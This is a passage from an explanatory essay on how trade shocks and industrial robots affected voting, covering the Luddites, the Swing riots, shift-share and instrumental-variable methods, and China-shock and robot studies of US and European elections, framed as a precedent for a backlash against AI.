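# Trade shocks, automation and populist voting as precedents for a political backlash against AI

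## The claim that displaced workers revolt, and how researchers test it

New machines and foreign trade tend to make a country richer while making some of its workers poorer. Economists and political scientists have spent much of the past decade studying how those workers and their towns then vote. Most of the research concerns two shocks. The first, known as the China shock, was the surge of Chinese manufactured imports into rich countries, which was steepest between 2000 and 2010. The second is the spread of industrial robots, which are reprogrammable, multipurpose machines that work without a human operator. Researchers test whether people who lose jobs to imports or machines turn against the political order, and their findings are now the closest available precedent for whether AI would have the same effect.

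A backlash is political action against a change, or against those blamed for it, through votes, protest or restrictive laws. In recent elections it has often taken the form of populism, politics that sets ordinary people against an elite said to have betrayed them. The idea that displaced workers revolt is much older than robots or populist parties, and the older evidence is in some ways easier to interpret.

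### Rulers, Luddites and wages

The best-known historical version of the argument comes from the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey, whose *The Technology Trap* (2019) separates technologies that replace workers from technologies that enable them. Enabling technologies make their users more productive and create new kinds of work, while replacing technologies take over what people do and leave them to retrain or look for other work. The same machine can enable some workers and replace others. *Political machinery* (Frey, Berger and Chen, 2018) gives the example of early spinning machines, which were simple enough for children to tend. By the 1830s children made up about half of the textile workforce, while adult male artisans lost their trade.

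People in that position have no reason to accept what the market gives them if they can get a better outcome through politics. For most of history they often could, because guilds fought inventions that threatened their members, and rulers who feared unrest tended to side with the guilds. In *automation a boon or bane for workers*, a review of Frey's book, the Brussels think tank FEPS describes how Francis I of Austria blocked new factories in Vienna and banned imports of new technology as late as the start of the nineteenth century. Frey thinks this resistance to new technology helps explain why incomes stagnated for so long, though it can only be part of the explanation, as FEPS acknowledges.

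Britain broke the pattern when its government came to see mechanisation as vital to its position in trade and used force against people who resisted. When the Luddites, textile workers who feared for their jobs, smashed machinery in 1811–13, the government sent 12,000 troops, more than Wellington had taken to the Peninsular War in 1808. Most of the rioters' countrymen could not vote, because the right to vote still depended on property. The Luddites had very little political power, and Frey's premise, as quoted in a review on a London School of Economics blog, is that the outcome for workers depends on "the societal distribution of political power".

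They also had a grievance that the wage figures support. According to the estimates that Frey and colleagues use, British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 14%. Working hours went up by about a fifth over a similar period, so hourly pay probably fell. Real wages then rose by 123% between 1840 and 1900, faster than output per worker, but a weaver who was thirty in 1815 would have been fifty-five when that rise began.

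Historians have argued over these wages for decades. Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson dated the improvement from soon after 1815. Charles Feinstein, using a revised cost-of-living index, found that wages barely grew until 1840, and the 14% figure is his. Gregory Clark's later price index gives a more optimistic series, in which wages pass their mid-eighteenth-century level in the 1820s. Robert Allen then reconciled the two indexes and got a result close to Feinstein's. Evidence on height and diet also tends to support the pessimists, since men were shorter in 1850 than in 1760 and calorie consumption per head was lower in 1850 than in 1800. Frey and colleagues side with the pessimists too, which seems the better reading, though on the optimists' figures workers waited a generation less for their wages to improve.

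War and population growth hurt living standards in the same years, so flat national wages do not show that machines were the cause. Allen's comparison between trades is stronger evidence. It compares the earnings of hand-loom weavers, which fell to bare subsistence as the power loom spread, with earnings in occupations that the new machines did not affect. In Northamptonshire, where the worsted cloth industry could not compete with the factories, large numbers of former weavers moved into farm labour over several decades, for much lower pay than weaving had once brought.

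In twentieth-century America, by contrast, railroad telegraphers, telephone operators and longshoremen lost their jobs to automation without anything like the Luddite risings. Frey and colleagues argue that this was because manufacturing was still expanding, schooling was improving, and most people who lost a job could move to a better-paid one. The share of national income going to the middle rose until the 1970s. In their view, resistance depends on how widely the gains spread, and the years since 1980 have been a return to the British pattern. From 1979 to 2013, American productivity grew by 64.9%, while the hourly compensation of the lower-paid 80% of workers grew by 8.2%.

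The story is plausible, but it compares one country with another a century later, when nearly everything else had changed too. Twentieth-century workers, for example, could vote. To test the claim, researchers need many places that were exposed to the same machine at the same time, but to different degrees.

### The Swing riots

Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, found such a case in the English countryside. In the Captain Swing riots, which began in August 1830, farm labourers and village craftsmen carried out more than 3,000 acts of arson, looting, machine-breaking and violence against the authorities across 45 counties. They often targeted threshing machines. Threshing, or beating grain loose from the husk, had provided up to half of a rural labourer's winter income, and a horse-driven machine raised output per worker about fivefold.

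No register of threshing machines exists, so Caprettini and Voth compiled a list. They searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to July 1830 for advertisements that mentioned a machine, mostly for farms for sale or lease, and added the machines listed in official surveys of agriculture. They then matched the list to riots in 9,674 parishes. The probability of a riot was 26.1% in parishes where they found a machine and 13.6% where they found none.

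That gap could understate or overstate the machines' effect on unrest. Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, which would hide part of the effect. Or some other feature of a parish may have encouraged both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore looked for something that would influence where farmers used machines but would not affect unrest in any other way, and chose soil type. Only wheat was worth threshing by machine, and British farmers preferred to grow wheat on light soils because heavy clay was hard to work. Parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes with none. Soil type had no detectable relation to unrest before 1830, but in 1830–32 parishes with light soil, and hence more machines, had more riots.

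The direction of this result is convincing, but its size is harder to take literally. In a plain comparison, each extra machine is associated with about 0.4 more riots, while the soil-based estimate is more than six. Caprettini and Voth attribute much of the difference to incomplete records of the machines. They note that of 320 parishes where rioters attacked threshing machines, only 36 had advertised one. If so few machines appeared in newspapers, each recorded machine represents several unrecorded ones, and the true effect of a single machine must be well below six riots.

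The most useful finding for later comparisons is that the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in the half of parishes nearer to a manufacturing centre as in the remoter half. Labourers who could walk to a factory town could look for work there instead of rioting. The link was also stronger where landlords had enclosed more of the common land, on which labourers used to keep a cow or some sheep. Caprettini and Voth call both patterns suggestive, because the soil method loses statistical power in the smaller samples and they had to rely on plain comparisons.

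An earlier discussion paper by the pair, also titled *Rage Against the Machines*, reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the riot areas, which would have been strong evidence for Frey's trap. The published article omits that claim and warns against drawing close parallels with the present. Threshing machines wiped out a main source of winter earnings for the largest group of workers in most counties, and because horses, women and boys could run them, they created no skilled jobs in exchange. Modern automation has mostly been slower and has affected smaller groups.

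### How the modern studies measure exposure

Today's displaced workers can vote, so modern studies examine election returns instead of the riots that Caprettini and Voth studied. They usually compare local labour markets. In the United States, these are commuting zones, groups of counties within which people live and work. The mainland has 722 of them.

The first obstacle is that nobody publishes a count of robots, or of Chinese imports, for each commuting zone. The International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, counts robots by country and industry, and trade statistics are similarly national. Researchers get around this with a shift-share measure, which combines national changes in each industry with the local mix of jobs. Park (2026), in *Shift-Share Designs in Political Science*, gives the general form:

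$$X_i = \sum_j w_{ij} D_j$$

Here $X_i$ is the exposure of place $i$, meaning how strongly the shock should hit it given the industries it had beforehand. The "shift" $D_j$ is the national change in industry $j$, and the "share" $w_{ij}$ is the fraction of local jobs in that industry. Exposure is the share times the shift, summed over all industries.

An invented example makes this concrete. Suppose that, nationally, robots per thousand workers rise by 10 in car making and by 0.1 in every other industry. One zone has 20% of its jobs in cars and another has 2%. Their scores are:

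$$0.20 \times 10 + 0.80 \times 0.1 = 2.08$$

$$0.02 \times 10 + 0.98 \times 0.1 \approx 0.30$$

The first zone is about seven times as exposed as the second. Neither number is a count of robots in local factories, so the first zone would still score 2.08 if its car plant had never bought one.

The example is fairly realistic. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo 2020), whose method most of the robot research uses, reports that the car industry had 38% of all industrial robots. A map of robot exposure therefore partly shows where cars are made, so Acemoglu and Restrepo had to check whether their results on jobs depended on that one industry, and found that they did not. The China-shock studies use the same method, but $D_j$ is the growth in Chinese imports in an industry, relative to how much the country buys of that industry's goods.

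With a score for every zone, the researcher estimates an equation of this kind:

$$\Delta Y_i = \alpha + \beta X_i + \text{controls} + \varepsilon_i$$

$\Delta Y_i$ is the change in employment or in a party's vote share. The controls account for other differences between places that might affect votes, such as education, age or the overall share of manufacturing. The main result is $\beta$, which measures how much more the outcome changed for each extra unit of exposure. The constant $\alpha$ captures changes common to all places, and $\varepsilon_i$ captures everything left over.

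These studies compare places, but the claim is about people. When a town with a car plant swings to a new party, the swing may come from laid-off welders, shopkeepers who have lost customers, or pensioners who dislike how the high street has changed. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that robots also reduced employment in construction, retail and personal services, so the harm spreads beyond factories. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2019) addressed this problem in *We Were The Robots*, a study of 14 Western European countries, by adding a score for individuals. They used a person's age, gender and education, together with the jobs that similar people used to hold in the same region, to estimate how likely that person would once have been to work in an occupation open to automation. The score therefore covers people who never lost a factory job because the job had gone before they could apply.

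### Instrumental variables, and what can still go wrong

Companies don't adopt robots at random, and Acemoglu and Restrepo mention two ways this could bias the estimate. American carmakers might buy robots because their unions push up wages, and the wage pressure could itself reduce hiring. Or a local recession in Detroit might change both what the car industry invests in and how many people have work. In either case, $\beta$ would include effects that robots didn't cause.

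The standard remedy is an instrumental variable, an outside source of variation that affects the shock but has no other connection to the outcome. For threshing machines, the instrument was soil. For robots, Acemoglu and Restrepo used adoption in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, which were ahead of the United States in robotics. European carmakers that bought robots in the same years probably did so because the robots had improved, which has nothing to do with a recession in Detroit. Acemoglu and Restrepo combined the European figures with each American zone's industry mix in 1970, before the technology mattered. The calculation first predicts each zone's American robot exposure from the European figures, then relates jobs or votes to the predicted part alone. Studies of the China shock use Chinese exports to other rich countries in the same way, and Anelli and colleagues use robot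 adoption in other countries.

This works only if the foreign figures don't reflect shocks that also affected American industries, and they may. A slump in world demand for steel, or competition from China, could hit the same industry in Sweden and Ohio and push firms in both places to automate. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge this problem. Their best evidence against it is that the zones most exposed to robots after 1990 had no unusual trend in jobs or wages in the previous two decades, and that the industries buying robots were mostly not the ones facing Chinese imports.

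An instrument can also be too weak to be useful. Frey and colleagues tried two in their study of the 2016 presidential election. The first combined European robot adoption with the industry mix of American zones in 1980. Researchers measure how well an instrument predicts the variable it stands in for with a statistic called F, which they generally want to be above 10. For this instrument, F fell from about 20 to 1 once all the controls were added, and the estimate became too imprecise to use. The second instrument used the same 1980 industry mix but with American robot adoption. It was much stronger, but American adoption may reflect troubles in the United States, which is the main problem that using European data was meant to avoid.

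The industry mix itself is another problem, because places that made cars in 1970 resemble each other in many ways besides their robots, including who lives there and how they tend to vote. *Quasi-Experimental Shift-Share Research Designs* (Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel, 2018) showed that the method can still work if the national shocks are as good as random and there are enough of them for the peculiarities of any one industry to average out. Robot data don't fit the second condition well, since they cover only 19 industries and one of them dominates. Robot studies therefore have to rely more heavily on the argument that exposed and unexposed places were comparable to begin with.

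Resemblance between places can also make the margin of error look too small. Two car towns in different states are likely to depart from their expected votes in similar ways, so they are not fully independent pieces of evidence. The usual corrections group places by state and miss this. *Shift-Share Designs* (2018) pointed out that the standard tests can therefore make a result look statistically solid when it is not, and proposed a replacement.

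Park checked 35 articles in political science journals for this problem and found that only a few of the recent ones argued for their assumptions and tested them. He also reanalyzed a well-known 2018 study by Colantone and Stanig that had linked Chinese imports to election results in Western Europe. Under the procedure he considered correct, the finding was no longer statistically significant. Park died before finishing the manuscript, and one reanalysis does not discredit the whole literature. It is still a reason to be wary of any single coefficient and to trust a finding more when several teams reach it with different instruments.

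### Why a local comparison gives no national total

Even a flawless study of this type measures a difference between places. The two invented zones have exposures of 2.08 and 0.30. If the estimate of $\beta$ is 1, each unit of exposure adds one percentage point to the vote for a challenger party, so the car zone should have moved 1.78 points further towards the challenger than the other zone.

Several histories fit that number. Robots may have added 2.08 points in one zone and 0.30 in the other. They may also have made goods cheaper for everybody, which pleased voters and took two points from the challenger in every zone. The effects would then be plus 0.08 and minus 1.70, and robots may have hurt the challenger overall. Or television may have spread the anger of the car towns across the country and added three points everywhere, making the effects 5.08 and 3.30. The gap is 1.78 in each case.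 The term $\alpha$ includes any effect that was the same everywhere, along with every other national trend, and the comparison cannot separate them.

Acemoglu and Restrepo show how much local and national effects on jobs and wages can differ. Between 1990 and 2007, the number of robots grew by roughly one per thousand workers. In the average commuting zone, this lowered the share of people in work by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77%, relative to a zone with no exposure. To estimate the national effect, they had to add a model of trade between zones, so that cheaper goods and higher profits from one place could benefit the rest. This reduced the estimates to 0.2 points and 0.42%. Each new robot eliminated about six jobs locally and 3.3 nationally, though the national figure is only as reliable as the trade model.

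Claims that a shock decided an election need a similar extra assumption. Frey and colleagues calculated that Donald Trump would have lost in 2016 without the recent growth in robots. They multiplied each county's exposure by the estimated effect and subtracted the result from his vote. This assumes that a county with no exposure voted exactly as it would have in a country without new robots, which the comparison cannot confirm. The problem grows as exposure becomes more even across places. If every zone had the same exposure, researchers could not estimate $\beta$ at all, however strongly voters had reacted.

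## Chinese imports and political polarization in the United States

Between 2000 and 2010, China's share of world manufacturing exports rose from 4.8% to 15.1%. In *Importing Political Polarization?*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) used this surge to test whether an economic shock can push voters away from the political centre, and cautiously concluded that it can. Their study is now the main American evidence that displaced workers turn against the political order.

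### What the imports did to jobs

Economists had expected the damage from Chinese imports to be mild. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) recall in *Places versus people* that the trade models of the time assumed people who lost factory jobs would move to other industries or regions, which would spread the losses thinly. Most of them stayed where they were. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2025) estimate in *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* that Chinese competition eliminated 1.5 to 2 million American manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007, about a quarter of the total decline. Over the longer period from 2001 to 2019, the share was 59.3%, according to *The China Shock and Its Enduring Effects*, a research summary from Stanford's SCCEI. Imports levelled off around 2010, but factories in exposed areas kept shrinking because they didn't replace workers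 who retired.

Trade with China left the United States as a whole slightly better off, partly because consumer goods became cheaper, according to Brookings' *On the persistence of the China shock*. The losses fell on places that made furniture, textiles and other goods that China had begun to export. By 2019, a commuting zone had lost about one manufacturing job in seven for each additional standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread between places) of exposure to Chinese imports.

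Exposed places eventually recovered, but the recovery mostly did not help the people who had lost out. By 2013, new jobs in shops, clinics, schools and restaurants had made up for the missing factory jobs. The people who took them were disproportionately young, female, Hispanic or foreign-born, and the pay was usually lower. Most of the original factory workers stayed in a declining industry with slower pay growth, while others stopped working. White men in exposed factories were less likely to move away than similar men elsewhere. Autor and colleagues think it is easy to see how this could produce divisive politics, since long-standing residents saw their town's workforce change while their own prospects did not improve.

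### Matching towns to congressional districts

The 2020 study of politics uses the shift-share method to measure exposure to the growth of Chinese imports from 2002 to 2010. Its instrument is the growth of Chinese imports in eight other rich countries. The main estimates also control for manufacturing's share of local jobs, so they largely compare factory towns that made goods China was starting to export with factory towns that made other goods.

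Congressional districts were harder to analyse because their borders do not follow those of local labour markets. North Carolina's 12th district, for example, was a narrow corridor that joined parts of Charlotte, Greensboro and Winston-Salem. Autor and colleagues divided the map into 3,772 pieces, each the overlap of one county with one district. They assigned each piece the trade shock of its commuting zone and weighted it by its share of the district's voting-age population, so that all 432 mainland districts had equal weight.

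Between the 2010 and 2012 elections, 425 of those districts were redrawn. Redrawing a district can change which party wins it even if no voter changes their mind. In elections that followed some redrawing, 15.7% of the redrawn districts switched party, compared with 3.8% of the others. The researchers therefore excluded any two-year period in which a district's borders changed and added up the changes in the remaining periods.

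### Television, donations and votes

The table gives the main results from Autor and colleagues. It compares a place at the 75th percentile of exposure, which was hit harder than three-quarters of the country, with a place at the 25th percentile. The last column shows each estimate divided by its standard error, a measure of how imprecise the estimate is. Researchers usually look for a value of about 2 or more, or about -2 or less, before they treat a result as more than chance.

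| Outcome | Period | Extra change in the more exposed place | Estimate ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News share of cable news audience | 2004–2012 | +5 points | 2.0 |
| Donations from liberal donors | 2002–2010 | +35% | 2.3 |
| Donations from moderate donors | 2002–2010 | +12% | 1.2 |
| Donations from conservative donors | 2002–2010 | +23% | 1.7 |
| Turnout in House elections | 2002–2010 | +2.6 points | 2.7 |
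| Republican share of House vote | 2002–2010 | −0.5 points | −0.2 |
| Chance of electing a Republican to the House | 2002–2010 | +11.8 points | 2.0 |
| Chance of electing a conservative Republican | 2002–2010 | +14.6 points | 1.9 |
| Republican share of presidential vote | 2000–2008 | +0.9 points | 1.9 |
| Republican share of presidential vote | 2000–2016 | +1.0 points | 1.9 |

The vote shares count only votes for Republicans and Democrats. The turnout result is the firmest. Several of the others are close to the usual threshold for statistical significance, and a slightly different analysis could put them on either side of it.

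The television figures come from Nielsen, which records what households watch. People in exposed areas didn't watch more cable news overall, but the share of the audience watching Fox News, the conservative channel, rose while CNN's and MSNBC's shares fell. By 2016 the effect was two to three times as large among non-Hispanic whites as among other viewers of the same age. Nielsen didn't follow the same households over time, so the figures can't show whether individual viewers switched channels.

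To study donations, the researchers used a database that gives donors similar scores if they fund the same candidates, so a group such as the National Rifle Association is scored far from the trade unions. Donations from both ends of the scale grew faster in exposed districts, which is the study's best evidence for polarization rather than a simple shift to the right. The finding is stronger for liberal donors, whose extra growth was 55% by 2016, compared with 26% for conservative donors, a figure that was no longer distinguishable from zero. Judging by donations alone, the China shock seems to have energized the left more than the right.

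Presidential elections are the simplest test because every county chooses between the same candidates. The effect there is about one point, which is modest given that county swings between 2000 and 2016 had a standard deviation of ten points. The estimate also depends on the controls. For 2000–2008, it more than tripled when the researchers controlled for local industries and occupations, then fell back to about its original value when they also controlled for region, population and past voting.

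### How Republicans won more seats with the same share of votes

House districts more exposed to Chinese imports became much more likely to elect a Republican, even though the Republican share of the vote hardly changed and may have dipped. This can happen because a shift in votes changes the winner only where the race is close. If Republicans fall from 70% to 66% in one district and rise from 48% to 52% in another, they gain a seat while their average share stays the same.

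Autor and colleagues found signs of this pattern. They called a district safe if one party had won at least 55% of the vote in every election from 2002 to 2010. Exposure to Chinese imports was associated with Republican gains in the 179 competitive districts and Republican losses in the safe ones, especially those Republicans already held. Exposed districts also became more likely to elect Republicans by narrow margins and less likely to elect them by landslides.

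None of the vote-share estimates behind this explanation is precise enough to rule out zero effect. The study also defines safe districts using results from the years it examines. Any district that changed hands therefore counts as competitive, so part of the contrast between safe and competitive districts may come from how they were sorted. The arithmetic is sound, but the study doesn't establish that this explanation accounts for the whole gap.

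The timing is also odd. The shock was nearly over by 2008, but exposed districts were no more likely to elect Republicans until the 2010 midterms, when the Tea Party, a movement on the Republican right, brought many new members into Congress. Perhaps discontented voters had to wait for candidates who appealed to them. But a severe recession and the election of Barack Obama also came between the shock and the 2010 result, and exposed places may have reacted to those events differently from other places.

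Most of the seats that conservative Republicans gained came from moderate Democrats. In counties where non-Hispanic whites were a majority in 2000, exposure to Chinese imports made conservative Republicans more likely to win. In the other counties, it raised liberal Democrats' chances by 21.5 percentage points over 2002–2016 and lowered moderate Democrats' chances by 21.1. Republicans gained seats overall because 370 of the 432 districts had white majorities, and replacing moderate Democrats with liberal ones elsewhere did not change the party balance.

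The estimates for majority-minority counties are, surprisingly, more precise than those for majority-white ones, though they rest on fewer than 300 of the 3,772 geographic units. Autor and colleagues warn that splitting the data this way raises the risk of false positives. They call their overall case "strong though not definitive", which seems fair, or perhaps slightly generous for the House results. An earlier paper by Che and colleagues found that exposed counties moved towards the Democrats. Autor and colleagues reply that its presidential estimate covers 1992 to 2008, mixes elections with and without a sitting president, and uses a very demanding set of controls. The disagreement suggests that voters hurt by trade had no fixed attachment to the Republicans.

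### Would slower import growth have changed the 2016 election?

A week after Donald Trump's victory, the same four economists circulated a short paper on it, which they later corrected. In *A Note on the Effect of Rising Trade Exposure*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2016) estimated that each extra percentage point of Chinese import penetration added 1.67 points to the Republican vote share between 2000 and 2016. They then calculated how many votes Trump would have lost to Hillary Clinton in each county if imports had grown more slowly.

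In the researchers' scenarios, Clinton wins Michigan if import growth is 10% lower. If it is 25% lower, she also wins Wisconsin, but Trump still leads by 280 electoral votes to 258. She wins the presidency only when the researchers halve import growth, which adds Pennsylvania and gives her 278 votes to Trump's 260. North Carolina also switched to Clinton in the abstract of the first version, which Lewis (2016) reproduces in *Where it was made*, but in the corrected version Trump keeps the state by 407 votes.

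These results are less certain than a list of states suggests. The estimate of 1.67 has a standard error of 0.70, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 3. At the bottom of that range, Trump would still have won if import growth had been halved. Like the similar calculation about robots by Frey and colleagues, this one also leaves out anything that affected all counties alike.

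Autor and colleagues call their scenario "extremely restrictive". It changes only the November vote, although the China shock had already altered the make-up of Congress and may have helped Trump win his party's nomination. They see little reason to think they have overstated the effect. Still, many other factors could have tipped three states in such a close election, and the exercise doesn't show that trade mattered more than any of them.

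### Why exposed voters might move apart

The simplest explanation for this polarization is competition for public money. When factories close, more people claim government benefits while local tax revenue falls, so groups compete harder for what is left. If white voters expect conservative Republicans to favour them, and minority voters expect liberal Democrats to favour them, the same shock will push white voters to the right and minority voters to the left. Autor and colleagues find this split in several of their measures.

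Other economists have proposed that a shock changes which group people feel they belong to. In a model by Nicola Gennaioli and Guido Tabellini, voters can see politics as a contest between rich and poor or between nationalists and cosmopolitans. If globalization makes the second contest more prominent, the people hurt by globalization will ask for more trade protection and less redistribution. That would explain why they might support a party that offers them fewer benefits.

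Politicians may also encourage the division. Edward Glaeser, Giacomo Ponzetto and Jesse Shapiro have modelled candidates who take extreme positions on divisive issues because these bring out their core supporters. Autor and colleagues suspect that the trade shock makes voters more conscious of their group identity and that candidates exploit this. The higher turnout and donations in exposed districts fit that account, but any hard-fought campaign could also produce them.

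The researchers use evidence on trade policy to choose between the explanations. The identity models predict that import shocks increase support for protection, while the explanation based on competition for public money makes no prediction about it. James Feigenbaum and Andrew Hall had found that legislators from exposed districts voted more often for protectionist bills. The increase was the same in safe Democratic and safe Republican seats, and about twice as large in competitive ones. Their voting on other issues didn't change systematically.

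This finding helps explain how Republicans gained from anger about imports even though they had supported free trade in principle since the 1950s. People in exposed districts seem to have agreed across party lines about the cause of their trouble, while disagreeing about almost everything else. The finding is a weak test of the identity models, though, because material interest could also explain it. A furniture worker has an obvious material interest in a tariff on Chinese furniture, which gives a legislator who wants that worker's vote a reason to support one.

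### The wider evidence on economic shocks and populism

A 2024 meta-analysis pooled 144 estimates from 36 studies of whether economic insecurity causes populism. All of the studies used designs meant to separate cause from correlation, and each reported at least one positive result. A recurring estimate is that economic insecurity accounts for about a third of recent populist surges.

Import exposure has a less consistent link to populism than some of the other causes studied. *Does economic hardship really explain populism?*, an essay reviewing the meta-analysis, reports that 28 of the 47 estimates for import exposure (60%) were positive and the rest were null or negative. For all causes together, 67% were positive. Cuts in public spending and people's own sense of hardship had more consistent links to populism, though the essay warns that people's sense of hardship may reflect mistaken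 impressions of the economy more than real losses.

Publication bias may also inflate these results, because journals and researchers tend to favour striking findings. In the 36 studies, small, imprecise studies report larger effects than big ones, which is a sign of this bias because a small study reaches statistical significance only if its estimate is large. The average partial correlation, which measures how closely insecurity and populism move together once other factors are held constant, is 0.058. Correcting for the bias leaves a positive correlation of 0.016, less than a third of the original figure. The "third of populist surges" estimate comes from the same body of published work and is probably too high as well, but it can't be reduced by the same proportion because it measures something different.

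*People not Places* (Ansolabehere and Aviña, 2025) more directly challenges the claim that import shocks turned communities against globalization. If they had, people in those communities should hold different opinions about it from people elsewhere. The paper tests this with about 640,000 survey responses from 2006 to 2023, covering roughly 300 questions on trade, immigration, international cooperation and the military. Nearly all the associations between local exposure to Chinese imports and respondents' opinions were too small to matter, and recent economic decline in a respondent's neighbourhood predicted opinions little better.

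That is a problem for the identity models, which depend on exposed voters becoming more protectionist. It casts less doubt on the election results. Ansolabehere and Aviña report associations without an instrumental variable, so other differences between places could hide an effect. Votes can also change while opinions stay the same. Someone who has always disliked free trade may begin to vote on it only after the local plant closes, or when a candidate first offers to do something about it.

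### Culture as a rival cause, or a link in the chain

Many political scientists think economic explanations miss the main cause of populist voting. Pippa Norris and Ronald Inglehart have described populism as a backlash against liberal social change. Diana Mutz, of the University of Pennsylvania, has argued that fear of losing group status explains support for Trump in 2016 better than personal economic hardship does. The China-shock research itself contains evidence for their view. White and minority areas hit by the same imports reacted differently, which lost income alone would not explain.

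Colantone, Ottaviano and Stanig (2024), in *A Popular Backlash Against Globalization?*, reply that economic and cultural causes reinforce each other. Economic shocks can change cultural attitudes and so votes, and cultural worries can increase the political effect of an economic loss. They call this "comorbidity", a medical term for illnesses that occur together and make each other worse. Six of the 36 studies in the meta-analysis found that part of the effect of an economic shock came through cultural attitudes.

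If that is right, a common way of comparing the two causes is misleading. Suppose a plant closure makes people fear for their group's standing, and that fear leads them to vote for Trump. A researcher who compares voters with equal levels of fear will find that the closure makes no further difference, and may conclude that economics was irrelevant, even though the closure caused the fear. This doesn't prove that closures usually cause the fear, since people in places that never had a factory feel it too.

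The two sides also often measure different things. In surveys like Mutz's, people report on their own finances, while the import studies measure what happened to a whole labour market. Most factory workers in exposed towns kept their jobs, and many of their neighbours had never worked in a factory. A retired teacher with a secure pension in a furniture town could report that her finances were fine and still vote differently because of what had happened to the town.

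## Industrial robots and votes in the United States and Western Europe

Import competition ruined whole industrial districts, says Italo Colantone, one of the economists behind the main European research on robots and voting. But firms that adopt robots are successful, he says in Bocconi University's account of his work, and they produce wealth that governments could in principle redistribute. Voters also have no foreign country to blame for robots. If voters exposed to robots still react much as voters exposed to Chinese imports did, the loss of work probably matters more to them than its cause.

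### Robot exposure and the swing to Trump

The best-known American test is Frey and colleagues' study of Trump's election in 2016. They used the shift-share formula to give every commuting zone an exposure score based on the growth in robots per thousand workers in each of 19 industries between 2011 and 2015. They then compared these scores with the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote between 2012 and 2016 in 3,108 counties. That share rose by 5.9 percentage points in the average county.

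In their preferred estimate, each unit of exposure added 1.309 points to that share, with a standard error of 0.381. Of the two invented zones from earlier, the car zone, with a score of 2.08, should therefore have swung 2.3 points further towards Trump than the other zone, with a score of 0.30. Given the standard error, the difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 3.7 points. Most real counties differed less in exposure. The estimated gap between a county at the 75th percentile of exposure and one at the 25th is 0.9 points, about the same as the effect of Chinese imports on the presidential vote.

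The estimate depends heavily on the method. A plain comparison with nearly all the controls gives 1.244 points per unit, but this falls to 0.545 when Frey and colleagues compare counties only with others in the same state. More than half of the association therefore came from differences between states, which could reflect anything else that set the industrial Midwest apart in 2016. The figure of 1.309 also comes from comparing counties within states, but it is higher because it uses an instrument based on American robot adoption. The European instrument, whose F-statistic falls to 1.0 with full controls, gives 6.758 with a standard error of 5.927, which is too imprecise to rule out either no effect or an implausibly large one.

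The association between robots and the swing to Trump is fairly convincing, since it holds after a long list of controls, including one for Chinese imports. But its true size could easily be half the preferred estimate. The standard errors account for similarities within a commuting zone but not between distant car-making towns, so the real uncertainty is probably larger than the reported standard error of 0.381.

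Frey and colleagues interpret the swing as a vote for radical change, and cite exit polls in which 82% of voters thought Trump was the better candidate to bring change. But Democrats held the White House throughout the four years in question, so voters in exposed counties may have been punishing the party in power. The two motives cannot be distinguished from a single election.

### Did robots decide the 2016 election?

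Frey and colleagues recalculated the vote as if robot exposure had grown more slowly, to see whether robots changed the result. The table shows the winner's lead, as a percentage of the vote, in the three states where the winner changes.

| | Actual result | 10% less robot growth | 75% less | 95% less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Trump by 0.22 | Clinton by 0.20 | Clinton by 2.92 | Clinton by 3.75 |
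| Wisconsin | Trump by 0.76 | Trump by 0.66 | Clinton by 0.05 | Clinton by 0.26 |
| Pennsylvania | Trump by 0.72 | Trump by 0.64 | Trump by 0.15 | Clinton by 0.01 |
| Electoral votes, Trump–Clinton | 306–232 | 290–248 | 280–258 | 260–278 |

Trump still wins in the scenario that removes three-quarters of the growth in robots. Clinton wins the presidency only in the last column, where she carries Pennsylvania by 0.01% of the vote, or a few hundred votes out of about six million.

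The estimate cannot support anything close to that precision. Because the calculation multiplies exposure by the coefficient, a smaller coefficient reduces every state's shift in proportion. In the last column, Trump's lead in Pennsylvania falls by 0.73 points, and he would have kept the state if it had fallen by less than 0.72. With a coefficient of about 1.29 instead of 1.309, he would have won Pennsylvania and the presidency, and the standard error is roughly twenty times as large as that difference. Even if robot growth had stopped, he would have won the presidency with a coefficient about 6% lower. With the plain estimate of 0.545, he loses only Michigan.

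Even if the preferred estimate is exactly right, robots may not have been the only decisive influence. Trump won the three states by 77,744 votes in total, so anything that moved one voter in a hundred from Clinton to him was decisive. Clinton also wins all three in the calculation about Chinese imports. Both claims can be true, as can similar claims about other influences on the campaign, because each calculation removes one cause and leaves the rest in place. Whether a cause "decided" an election depends as much on how close the race was as on how strong the cause was.

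### Robots and the radical right in Europe

The 2019 working paper by Anelli and colleagues covers 83 parliamentary elections in 14 Western European countries between the early 1990s and 2016, so its results depend less on which party was in power at any one election. It compares districts within the same country and election, so the national government's popularity cannot explain the results unless it varied with local robot exposure. Europe's many parties also make it easier to see which way voters moved. The study concentrates on radical-right parties, such as France's Front National and the Sweden Democrats, which combine nationalism, opposition to immigration and hostility to established parties.

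Regions one standard deviation more exposed to robots in the two years before an election gave radical-right parties 1.8 percentage points more of the vote. This is a substantial effect, since the parties' average share was 5.7%. However, the district analysis compares levels of radical-right support between regions, not changes within each region. A car-making region that had long favoured such parties for other reasons would therefore count as evidence that robots matter.

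Anelli and colleagues therefore also estimate each person's exposure, using survey data on about 98,000 voters. Scoring people by how easily a machine could do their current job could be misleading, because robots may already have changed which job they hold. The working paper gives the example of a factory worker who loses a well-paid job to a robot and becomes a janitor in a fast-food restaurant. Janitors score low on exposure to automation, so the measure would class this worker as safe, despite the clear loss. If the same worker were still unemployed, there would be no job to score.

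To avoid this, the score uses the job each person would probably have had before the robots came, which the researchers predict from employment records of the early 1990s. The exposure of person $i$ is:

$$E_i = \Delta R \times \sum_j \hat{P}_{ij}\,\theta_j$$

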